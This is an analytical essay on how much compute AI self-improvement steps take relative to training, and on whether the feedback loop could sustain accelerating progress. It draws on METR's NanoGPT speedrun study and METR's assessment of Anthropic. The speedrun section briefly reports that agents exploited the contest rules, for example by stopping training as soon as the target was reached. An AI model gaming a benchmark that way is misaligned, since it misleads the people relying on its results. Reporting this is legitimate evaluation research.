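Suppose users run 500 trillion tokens through the earlier hypothetical model, which took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train. That takes 10^26 FLOP. If every user's agent also improved itself at EvoSkill's highest rate, the updates would take another 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP, or 13 times the training compute. With the notes, the updates would take at most 1.2% of the training compute. A step that takes little compute for one agent can therefore take a great deal in total if each agent has to do it separately, which is a reason to share improvements or build them into the next model's weights.

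### Training a model on its own attempts

Self-improvement steps that change a model's weights take more compute than those that don't. The best-known example with a public figure for the base model's training compute is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on its V3 model and released in January 2025. DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning on problems, many of them in maths and programming, where a program could often check the answers.

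DeepSeek says developing R1 took about 147,000 hours on H800 chips. That is 5.3% of the 2.788 million H800 hours used to train V3. About 101,000 of the 147,000 hours went into R1-Zero, an experimental version that came before R1. Excluding R1-Zero would lower the ratio to 1.6%, but it should be counted because it was part of the research that led to R1.

R1 would therefore exceed a 3% limit measured in chip-hours, but it might meet one measured in FLOP. V3's chips ran at about 33% of their peak speed, and reinforcement learning usually runs at a lower percentage. If the chips averaged less than 19% of peak while training R1, the step used less than 3% of V3's FLOP. Denain and Wu's main assumption for reinforcement learning is 5% to 20% of peak, so R1 would probably meet Helm-Burger's limit as he wrote it.

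The training produced a large gain for little compute. On the 2024 AIME, a maths competition for American school students, V3 scored about 39% and R1 about 80%. If G is about 10, Epoch AI's central estimate for reasoning models, the training easily passes the break-even test, ignoring the extra compute used for longer answers.

R1 is only partly a case of self-improvement. The model learned from its own attempts, but DeepSeek's researchers devised the method, chose the problems and decided what to reward. The 5.3% is best read as the compute used to apply a method that people had already devised.

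PostTrainBench tests whether an AI agent can do the researchers' part. The agent gets one H100 and ten hours to make a small open model that has only been pre-trained as good as it can at a given benchmark. The chip can perform at most 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP in that time. Pre-training a model with 4 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens, as Alibaba did for one of its Qwen3 models, takes about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, so f is at most 0.004%, not counting the agent's own inference. In the first published results, the agents improved the models but remained well behind the developers' own tuned versions.

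A different weakness of this ratio is that the agent is a large frontier model training a small one, so it isn't improving itself. The agent can also draw on knowledge that the small model lacks. Using the agent's own training compute as the denominator would make f far smaller still, but wouldn't show whether the agent could improve a model as strong as itself.

### Making the next training run cheaper

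The compute used to find an improvement to the training process can be recovered through savings in the runs that use it. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, tests the results and builds on the best ones. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a faster way to carry out some of the matrix multiplications in Gemini's training, which cut total training time by 1%.

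Suppose a search uses a fraction c of the compute for one training run, and its result saves a fraction s of every later run. After n runs of the same size, the search has saved more than it used if:

c < n × s

A search that reduces training compute by 1% must use less than 1% of a run's compute to produce a net saving on that run alone. A search that uses 3% needs more than three runs of the same size. Developers may reach that point quickly because they train many models and run many experiments, and they reach it sooner if later runs are larger. On a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which costs an estimated $1.1 billion, a 1% saving is worth about $11 million. A search for a gain like AlphaEvolve's could therefore cost millions of dollars and still be worthwhile. But outsiders can't calculate the actual ratio because they don't know how much compute the search or Gemini's training used.

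Published successes also give a biased picture. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, says several reports, including the one on AlphaEvolve, are hard to generalise from because people rarely report failed searches and nobody knows how much human effort the same gain would have taken.

METR gives agents and humans the same problem and compares what they achieve for the same money. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and a human would make equal progress. The agent is the better investment only below that budget.

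METR measured this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model (124 million parameters) to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

To estimate the cost of human labor, METR interviewed two frequent contributors, who had spent about 142 hours on six records that together gave a 9.8% improvement. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record, then raised those estimates because the model had underestimated the hours the two contributors reported. Together, the interviews and the model's estimates gave about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This is probably too low, since it leaves out most of the time people spent discussing ideas or reading research.

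METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each for chips and inference, starting from a version that trains in 85.56 seconds. After METR re-tested the results:

- GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had found no real improvement, so their horizons were $0. Their apparent progress came from random variation in the timings.
- The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.
- Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a gain of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 achieved about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300.

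The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. Some changes were useful, such as a faster way to load training data, but others exploited the rules, for example by stopping training as soon as the model reached the target.

The horizons depend strongly on the estimated human cost. If humans needed only $1,000 for a 1% improvement, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall from $3,300 to $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400. The ranking of the two best models changes little, and the gain doesn't depend on the human estimate.

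The cost ratio here is extremely high, in contrast to the extremely low ratios for the scaffolds. A training run of 85.56 seconds on eight H100s takes 0.19 chip-hours, which cost about 38 cents at $2 per chip-hour. An agent that spends a $10,000 budget costs about 26,000 times as much as the run it is trying to improve. Human contestants would also far exceed a 3% limit, because one hour of their time costs as much as hundreds of runs.

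Such a search makes sense only if the discovery also works on larger models. A 1.5% gain would repay the $10,000 search on a single training run that cost about $670,000. If only the part of the gain that the maintainer would accept carries over, the run would have to cost about $1.1 million. One human discovery from the NanoGPT speedrun, the Muon optimiser (a method for adjusting a model's weights), has become widely used. But the maintainer thought the agents' changes, mostly "fiddling with knobs", would be less useful for other models.

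The agents also relied more on compute, and less on ideas, than human contributors did. One human contributor spent about $3,000 on chips for 18 records, or about $170 each. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, so an agent that used its full budget spent $7,000 to $9,000 on them for a gain that METR equates to one or two human contributions. Per contribution, that is roughly 20 to 50 times what the human contributor spent on compute. METR thinks its set-up was wasteful because the agents had constant access to 32 chips, but it doubts that cheaper experiments would raise the largest gain the agents could find.

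This limit explains why a developer can't rely on running a cheap agent repeatedly. METR compares optimisation to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples faster than a human does, but leaves none there for a second agent. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept finding improvements as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, so newer models seem able to find harder improvements.

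### Small costs and narrow gains

The table shows how far the ratios differ when the type of change and the denominator differ:

| Case | What changed | Cost | Gain | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Agent Search | Scaffold | $300 to $500 | 4 to 25 points over chain of thought | About 0.002% or less, using GPT-4o's low estimate |
| Gödel Agent | Scaffold | About $15 | 6 to 36 points over chain of thought | Unknown for GPT-3.5, but tiny |
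| EvoSkill, in Zhang and colleagues' test | Scaffold | 281 to 716 million tokens | 0.9 points on average | About 0.002% or less, assuming 14.8 trillion training tokens |
| Simple Reflection with Notes | Scaffold | 0.2 to 0.4 million tokens | 4.7 points on average | Under 0.00001%, on the same assumption |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Weights | 147,000 chip-hours | From 39% to 80% on a maths competition | 5.3% in chip-hours, probably under 3% in FLOP |
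| PostTrainBench | Weights of a smaller model | 10 chip-hours, plus inference | Less than the developers' own tuning | At most 0.004% of the smaller model, before inference |
| AlphaEvolve | Training process | Unknown | 1% less training time | Unknown |
| METR's agents | Training process | Up to $10,000 | Up to 1.5% less training time | Up to 26,000 times one small run |

Apart from DeepSeek-R1 and perhaps AlphaEvolve, these steps used little enough compute that a university group could have run them. A limit of 3% of training compute would rarely have stopped anyone from improving a scaffold. It is more likely to matter for changes to a model's weights, where R1 is close to the limit. For experiments on very small models, the limit gives absurd results unless the percentage is taken of the compute for the large training run that will use the discovery.

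Most of the gains were narrow. The scaffolds improved scores on particular sets of questions, and METR's agents improved one training program. R1's gains were larger and broader, but it is also the case in which people did most of the inventing.

Few of the experiments test whether an improved system gets better at making further improvements. In Meta Agent Search, the same unchanged GPT-4o designs every agent, so better agents don't improve the designer. The methods Zhang and colleagues tested also keep the same update procedure throughout. METR's agents worked for days, but on a program for training a different, much smaller model.

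Gödel Agent comes closest, because it can rewrite the code it uses to improve itself. In some runs it did, adding a more detailed analysis of its errors and the ability to test changes in parallel. But when Yin and colleagues started it with a strong method for the number puzzles, it soon stopped improving. When they started it with a weak method, it improved more but did not surpass the strong one. At $15 a run, a laboratory could repeat this experiment thousands of times with a current model and measure whether the rewritten code finds the next improvement faster.

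## Whether cheap steps add up to lasting acceleration

The low cost of many self-improvement steps suggests a simple argument:

- A step takes little compute compared with training.
- A developer can therefore afford many steps.
- Each step makes the next one easier to find.
- Progress therefore accelerates.

Published experiments support the claim that self-improvement steps take little compute relative to training, at least for scaffolds. A developer can run many steps only if later ones take about as much compute as early ones. The claim that each step helps to find the next is the weakest, because few experiments test it. Even if it is true, progress may not accelerate, since improvements get harder to find as developers use up the easy ones. For example, progress slows if a step makes a system 5% better at research but the next improvement takes 10% more research to find.

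### The price of a series

A developer with one final training run a year and ten times that run's compute for R&D, roughly OpenAI's ratio in 2024, could take about 333 steps a year if each used 3% of the run's compute, or 10,000 if each used 0.1%. It could take only 10 to 20 if each used 50% to 100%, Helm-Burger's later estimate for a generation of progress. The real numbers would be lower because the final run and other research also need compute.

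These figures assume that every step costs the same. If each step costs r times as much as the one before, and the first costs f₁, then n steps cost:

total = f₁ × (r^n − 1) ÷ (r − 1)

With a first step at 0.1% of training compute, the series can turn out very differently:

| Cost of each step, relative to the last | Cost of ten steps | Steps that ten final runs' compute would buy |
|---|---|---|
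| Half | 0.2% | No limit |
| The same | 1% | 10,000 |
| 10% more | 1.6% | 72 |
| Twice | 102% | 13 |

The first step takes the same compute in every row, so a forecaster can't use that figure to tell which row applies. If each step takes twice the compute of the one before, lowering the first step from 0.1% to 0.01% of training compute allows only three more steps, 16 instead of 13. Keeping the first step at 0.1% but slowing the growth in compute from 100% to 10% per step allows 59 more, 72 instead of 13.

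Later steps also take longer if each needs more compute than the last. Suppose the developer uses its ten final runs' worth of compute evenly over a year and takes one step at a time. If the first step uses 0.1% of a final run's compute, it takes less than an hour. If the compute needed doubles with each step, the thirteenth takes about five months.

The total gain from a series of steps can also level off when each step uses the same amount of compute, because the gains shrink. Ten steps with a G of 1.2 each multiply to a total gain of about 6.2. But if the first step has a G of 1.2 and each later gain is half the size of the previous one on a logarithmic scale, the total never exceeds 1.44, however many steps the developer takes.

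For progress to accelerate on a fixed compute budget, each gain of the same size must take less compute than the last. A better system reduces the compute needed for the next gain, while the shortage of easy improvements increases it. Economists who study innovation have a standard way to compare these two effects.

### The strength of the feedback loop

Nine economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR applied this method to AI in September 2026. They measured each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If increasing the number of researchers by 1% increases discoveries by 0.5%, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.5.

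They track algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the same capability takes half the training compute. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2's accuracy in predicting text, efficiency grew 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

Efficiency affects the pace of new discoveries in two ways. The direct effect is that past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found an elasticity well below 1 for this effect, so steady growth has required more and more research. The other effect runs through AI itself. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which then help to find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and adding the direct effect gives the total:

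total = direct effect + (effect of capabilities on discovery × effect of efficiency on capabilities)

If the direct effect of efficiency on discovery is 0.4, the effect of capabilities on discovery is 0.5, and the effect of efficiency on capabilities is 0.8, the total effect is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. A 1% rise in efficiency then speeds up discovery by only 0.8%. The growth rate is the pace of discovery divided by the level of efficiency already reached, so it falls. To keep it constant, the effect of capabilities on discovery would have to be 0.75.

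If the total exceeds 1, growth speeds up even with a fixed number of human researchers and fixed compute, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. At 1, growth is steady, and below 1 it gradually stops unless someone keeps adding researchers or compute. Even full automation of AI research would not guarantee acceleration, because the automated researchers would face the same shortage of easy improvements.

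### Fifteen per cent needed, nine per cent estimated

To compare this condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into a product of three numbers, which must exceed 1:

- The return to research is the growth in efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. They take a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples each year, and assume that staff and chips for experiments also roughly triple. The return is then 1.
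- The effect of efficiency on capabilities comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score for results on many benchmarks. They find a value of about 6.5, which means that ten times the training compute adds about 15 points.
- The effect of capabilities on research effort is the hardest to measure. They say they have almost no evidence for it, so they calculate how large it would have to be.

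One more ECI point has to raise research productivity by at least 1 ÷ (1 × 6.5), or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period. By the end, Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

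This comparison is rough. The staff survey comes from the system card for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. People are also only one input to research, so a fourfold gain in their productivity raises the productivity of research as a whole by less than that.

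The 9% figure may be too low for the newest models, because it is an average over 16 points and the effect has probably grown. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, it would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to keep rising. They cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

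The threshold is equally uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast efficiency grows, and the choice among them can reverse the conclusion:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold, as in their calculation | 3-fold | 15% |
| 2.5-fold, an estimate for pre-training at frontier scale | 3-fold | 18% |
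| 10-fold, an estimate for pre-training and post-training together | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold, if spending on AI researchers rises quickly | 23% |

At tenfold growth in efficiency, 9% would be enough. The formula for the return to research is also exact only while efficiency grows at a steady rate, so it would become unreliable when progress began to accelerate. In a note on the paper, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill, both at METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The calculation is more useful for deciding what to measure than for showing that AI progress is below the threshold.

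A second way to estimate the effect of capabilities on research effort uses the developer's budget. If the developer divides its budget efficiently, the effect equals the share of R&D spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a number for how well making the AI more capable substitutes for running more copies of it. Estimates from 2023 put that number at roughly 0.15 to 0.3. For the effect to reach the threshold of 0.15, a developer would have to spend about half its R&D budget on running AI researchers if the number is 0.3, and all of it if the number is 0.15.

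No AI company has published this share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for coding by its own models had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not give the current figure. If the share is still small, and OpenAI spends its money well, then the self-improvement loop is probably weak. A developer that got more progress from an extra dollar spent on research done by AI than from other spending would move money there until the difference disappeared. Very low spending on research done by AI is therefore not a sign that self-improvement is about to accelerate.

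### Why the cost ratio drops out

The ratio f does not appear anywhere in the condition. To see why, write the pace of discovery as:

discovery = k × (research effort)^a × (efficiency)^b

Here k is the number of discoveries a given amount of research produces, and a and b are elasticities. If every step suddenly took ten times as much compute, k would fall to a tenth of its value and progress would be ten times slower. But a 1% rise in efficiency would still change the pace of discovery by the same percentage, because k multiplies the pace both before and after the rise. The condition depends on such percentages, so the fall in k would not change whether it is met.

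A series of self-improvement steps can therefore continue even if the first step takes a lot of compute. Suppose the first step uses 60% of training compute and each later step uses 10% less than the one before. The whole series, however long, uses less compute than six training runs. If the first step instead uses 0.1% and each later step uses twice as much as the one before, the total passes six training runs at the thirteenth step.

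The level of f still determines how fast progress is at the start and who has enough compute to begin. To learn whether the series continues, a researcher would need to estimate r from the compute used in several consecutive steps with equal gains. Helm-Burger's requirement that the steps be recursive addresses this question more directly than his 3% limit does.

### How far short the loop may be

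In a guest post on the economist Noah Smith's blog, the futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI progress to be very fast compared with other technologies, and acknowledges that he may be underestimating it, as many forecasters have.

This shortfall is much larger than the gap between 9% and 15%, but the caveats Cunningham and colleagues give would account for much of it. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour also counts for a third of research effort, making staff four times as productive multiplies total effort by the cube root of four, or about 1.6. Over 16 ECI points, that is about 3% per point, a fifth of the 15% threshold. If staff productivity rose less than fourfold, the shortfall would be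 larger.

Naam also uses data OpenAI published about its own research. OpenAI's models succeeded without human help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The longest tasks they completed with 80% reliability would take a person only about 15 minutes, and results in July 2026 were no better than the January-to-July average. But on METR's benchmark of coding tasks, Mythos Preview reached 80% reliability on three-hour tasks, and Naam extrapolates to task lengths of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and eleven for GPT-6 Astra. Claude also depends on people in Anthropic's data, where it collaborates on or leads more than 90% of R&D tasks but completes none autonomously.

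Naam acknowledges that OpenAI's tasks and METR's are not directly comparable. He has good evidence that AI cannot yet do research alone, but it is less relevant to whether AI is speeding research up, since an assistant that needs correcting every 15 minutes can still save a researcher most of the day's work. Smith, who is agnostic about an intelligence explosion, says Naam's case depends on many assumptions. He also doubts the dispute matters much in practice, because he expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most areas soon, with or without an explosion.

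### Losses along the way

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, argues in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that the self-improvement loop will weaken over time. In his view, recursive self-improvement requires that models can keep improving themselves, that each model brings larger improvements than the last, and that the process doesn't lose efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions, making progress closer to linear than exponential.

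His main example of friction is that AI agents do well at optimising one measure, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He says that more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially in achieving it without making the model worse at other tasks. Lowering a model's error in predicting text also doesn't necessarily make the model more useful or better at designing experiments. He adds that using more agents on a problem produces more repetition. El and colleagues saw something similar when their designed agents tended to solve the same questions.

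Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways in which such narrowness could end an acceleration. First, some algorithms are already close to their maximum efficiency. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, no improvement can make it more than twice as efficient. Second, some algorithms depend on parts that AI cannot yet improve. Suppose two processes each use half of the training compute, and AI reduces the compute needed for one to almost nothing. Training becomes twice as efficient, but progress then stalls until something improves the other process. In both cases the feedback is real and may exceed the threshold for a while, but the acceleration is temporary.

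They also consider an acceleration that continues but stays narrow. AI systems might keep getting better at optimising algorithms, which are easy to test, but improve more slowly at work that is hard to grade. They think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration, though a narrow system could discover methods that help with everything else.

Lambert also cites an argument by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen that progress in understanding intelligence makes further progress harder. As evidence, he quotes a claim that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. Patents are a poor measure of progress, and the direct effect in Cunningham and colleagues' condition already allows for ideas getting harder to find. Lambert would need to show that better AI doesn't outweigh that effect, which he can't do with patent data from before computers existed.

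The best reply to Lambert is that nobody has shown his frictions to be strong enough to prevent lasting acceleration. Cunningham and Whitfill list many possible bottlenecks, including data, compute and narrow capabilities, but they find overwhelming evidence for none of them and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Lambert's forecast covers the next few years, and he expected at least a year of rapid progress first, so rapid progress in 2026 does not refute it.

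### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any change was due to AI.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data.

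METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on tasks with clear specifications about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

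The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump with Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. The internal models released to staff since then make that explanation much harder to defend.

The estimate also depends on how METR analysed the scores, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other reasonable choices. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4 times. One explanation is that the index understates Anthropic's earlier progress, which would exaggerate the change. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. There is fairly good evidence that Anthropic sped up, but weaker evidence that its pace doubled.

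METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI, but called this figure substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled, the estimate implies that Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution. METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster, but thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025.

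Most of AI's contribution came from helping people. METR found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". Staff using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double the figure they reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

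A twelvefold gain in productivity is compatible with a doubled pace, since the gain multiplies total effort by about 2.3 if labour counts for a third of research effort. But the reports come from informal polls and interviews, and METR (2026) has warned against relying on such evidence. Its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report found that a staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, its framing and people's difficulty in judging their own productivity.

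### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions listed in Bot Mutiny include estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Without this material, readers lack much of what they would need to test whether the self-improvement loop is strong enough to sustain itself.

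Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help competitors go faster and so increase the risks that worry METR. This is a real reason for secrecy. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but his agreement is not an independent check because Anthropic supplied the data.

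Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) objects that the public received a conclusion without the evidence for it. It cites Anthropic's August risk report, which said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 for one indicator from the private data, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but hid how close it was to two, which matters because Anthropic has used a sustained doubling as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's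 early warning threshold.

METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also disclosed that Anthropic withdrew, before METR had reached a conclusion, from a planned check of how the company splits compute between safety and capabilities. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's team was not unanimous. They also report METR's warning that the speedup might not extend to messy tasks, which are harder to define and grade.

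### Faster, but not yet self-sustaining

Even if Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI caused most of the change, the acceleration may not be self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues' condition holds people, chips and other outside inputs fixed, while METR observed a company whose inputs could change. AI systems that do research need compute to run, so part of AI's contribution may come from using more compute to run them rather than from making them better. OpenAI's 100-fold increase is an example, but a share of research compute can grow that much twice only if it starts below 0.01%.

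A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still double the rate at which efficiency grows. Suppose that a 10% increase in research effort raises efficiency by 10%, and that each gain in efficiency improves AI's research ability enough to add a further gain half as large. The further gains are 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, which brings the total close to 20%. Efficiency therefore grows twice as fast as it would without the loop while the developer keeps adding staff and compute at the same rate, but growth slows toward zero after the developer stops adding them.

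The loop in this example has half the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration. The 9% and 15% figures correspond to a strength of about 0.6. METR's finding is therefore compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the threshold has not been reached, but doesn't confirm that conclusion. A one-time improvement in AI tools could also double the pace for a while, until the next improvements became harder to find.

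METR saw no significant bottleneck to further progress over the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments. It concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more information, and it was not confident in its latest view.

The recent reports from Anthropic's staff could mean that the loop has grown stronger. Their estimate of their own productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. Taken at face value, and ignoring other inputs, this gain would exceed 15% per ECI point if the newer model scored less than about five points higher. If labour counts for only a third of research effort, the newer model would have to score less than two points higher for the gain to exceed 15% per point. Anthropic could check this with its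 own scores and a better measure of productivity than a poll.

Acceleration could also last for years even if algorithmic improvement alone doesn't meet the condition. More capable models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for the chips and data used to produce still more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop can push the total above the threshold even when the algorithmic loop falls short. The economic loop would probably be slower, because a company has to earn or raise the money and wait for new data centres.

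## Scale, data and time, which the ratio leaves out

A developer that can't wait for new data centres has to find improvements with the chips it already has. Those chips could run thousands of improvement steps that each use little compute, but small experiments help only if their results hold for large models. The developer also needs time and data to train each new model, and a FLOP count doesn't measure either.

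### When a small experiment is enough

Helm-Burger expected an improvement found in a tiny model to work in a large one too. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, examined when this is true. They call an advance compute-independent if it brings similar gains at every scale. A compute-dependent advance helps little or even does harm at low compute, but brings large gains at high compute.

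They trained two versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, on web text for 50,000 steps each. Then they added techniques and counted how many steps the model needed with each one to match the ordinary model's final error in predicting text. A technique that reaches that error in 25,000 steps has a G of 2. If a technique never reached it, they took the lowest error it did reach and counted how many steps the ordinary model had needed to get that low.

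| Technique | What it does | G, smaller model | G, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the model in a stable range | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Encode the order of the tokens | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Moves less data around the chip during attention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Stores less data about earlier tokens | 0.67 | 0.93 |
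| Sparse attention | Compares each token with only some earlier ones | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues class layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention as compute-independent, and their combined gain of about 3.5 is the study's main experimental result. But the gain falls to 1.8 in a model about twice the size, so it may depend on scale and shrink as models grow. Two small models aren't enough to confirm this, especially as the full-sized version normally trains for about 600,000 steps.

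The study relies on published results for the largest advances. The most important of these advances is the transformer, the attention-based architecture behind today's language models. The base transformer used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to match or beat a translation model that had used 7.7 × 10^19, and a larger one matched a system that had used about 50 times its compute. Sanderson and colleagues therefore put the transformer's G at 20 to 50. They estimate 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts designs.

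Henry Josephson, who worked on the study, argues in a guest article for Epoch AI that compute-dependent advances bring gains of 10 to 50 times or more and account for perhaps 99% of the total. He also says researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate these advances. If so, an AI system with a small compute budget would find mostly small improvements.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that the transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention all came from papers with experiments of about 10^19 FLOP. He thinks researchers probably first found them with 5 to 100 times less compute. At 25% utilisation, 10^19 FLOP takes about 11 hours on one H100 and costs $22. The base transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train, which supports his argument.

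Greenblatt also considers multi-query attention a poor test because its purpose is to make inference more efficient. Anyone can calculate how much memory it will save in a large model without training one.

Sanderson and colleagues accept that researchers may often first identify compute-dependent advances in small experiments, so the dispute is mainly about verification. Greenblatt argues that gains that grow with scale are no obstacle if they grow predictably, though he grants that the unpublished techniques in leading models may be much less predictable. Josephson points out that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory can now use dozens or hundreds of H100s.

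The cost ratio f depends heavily on how small an informative test can be. Suppose an AI system has 20 promising ideas and has to test each in a separate run:

| Compute for each test, as a share of the reference run | Compute for 20 tests |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 20% |
| 10% | 200% |

A limit of 3% of training compute allows the search if tests at 0.1% are reliable, but not if the tests have to be ten times larger.

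### Gains that grow with compute

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found stronger evidence of scale dependence. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they tried to account for an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern techniques from a small model and measured how much compute each saved. Most had a G below 2. Together, all the changes they tested, including the transformer, gave a gain of 7.9 over an LSTM, the leading type of language model before the transformer. This was less than the 21.7 they would have got by multiplying the individual gains.

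They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, none with more than 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues get a total gain of 3,360:

- The change from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352.
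- A better balance between model size and training data accounts for 3.7.
- The other techniques account for 2.6.

At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the same period might be only about 20. Much of what looks like a steady stream of discoveries may therefore come from using a few discoveries at ever larger scale. A series of growing mixture-of-experts models is estimated to become 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs, but no more efficient compared with ordinary transformers.

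This matters for self-improvement on a fixed stock of chips, which can't benefit from scaling up. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, argues for rapid self-improvement in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), but concedes that this problem "could very plausibly block" it. Forethought suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. In Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, that slowdown would raise the productivity gain needed per ECI point from 15% to 31%.

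The extrapolation is the weak part of the argument. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, and that the transformer's advantage was 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16. Extending a straight line through those points on logarithmic scales gives an advantage of about 14,000 at 10^23 FLOP. If the line were a quarter less steep beyond the measured range, the advantage would be about 2,800. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data probably explains more easily than scale does.

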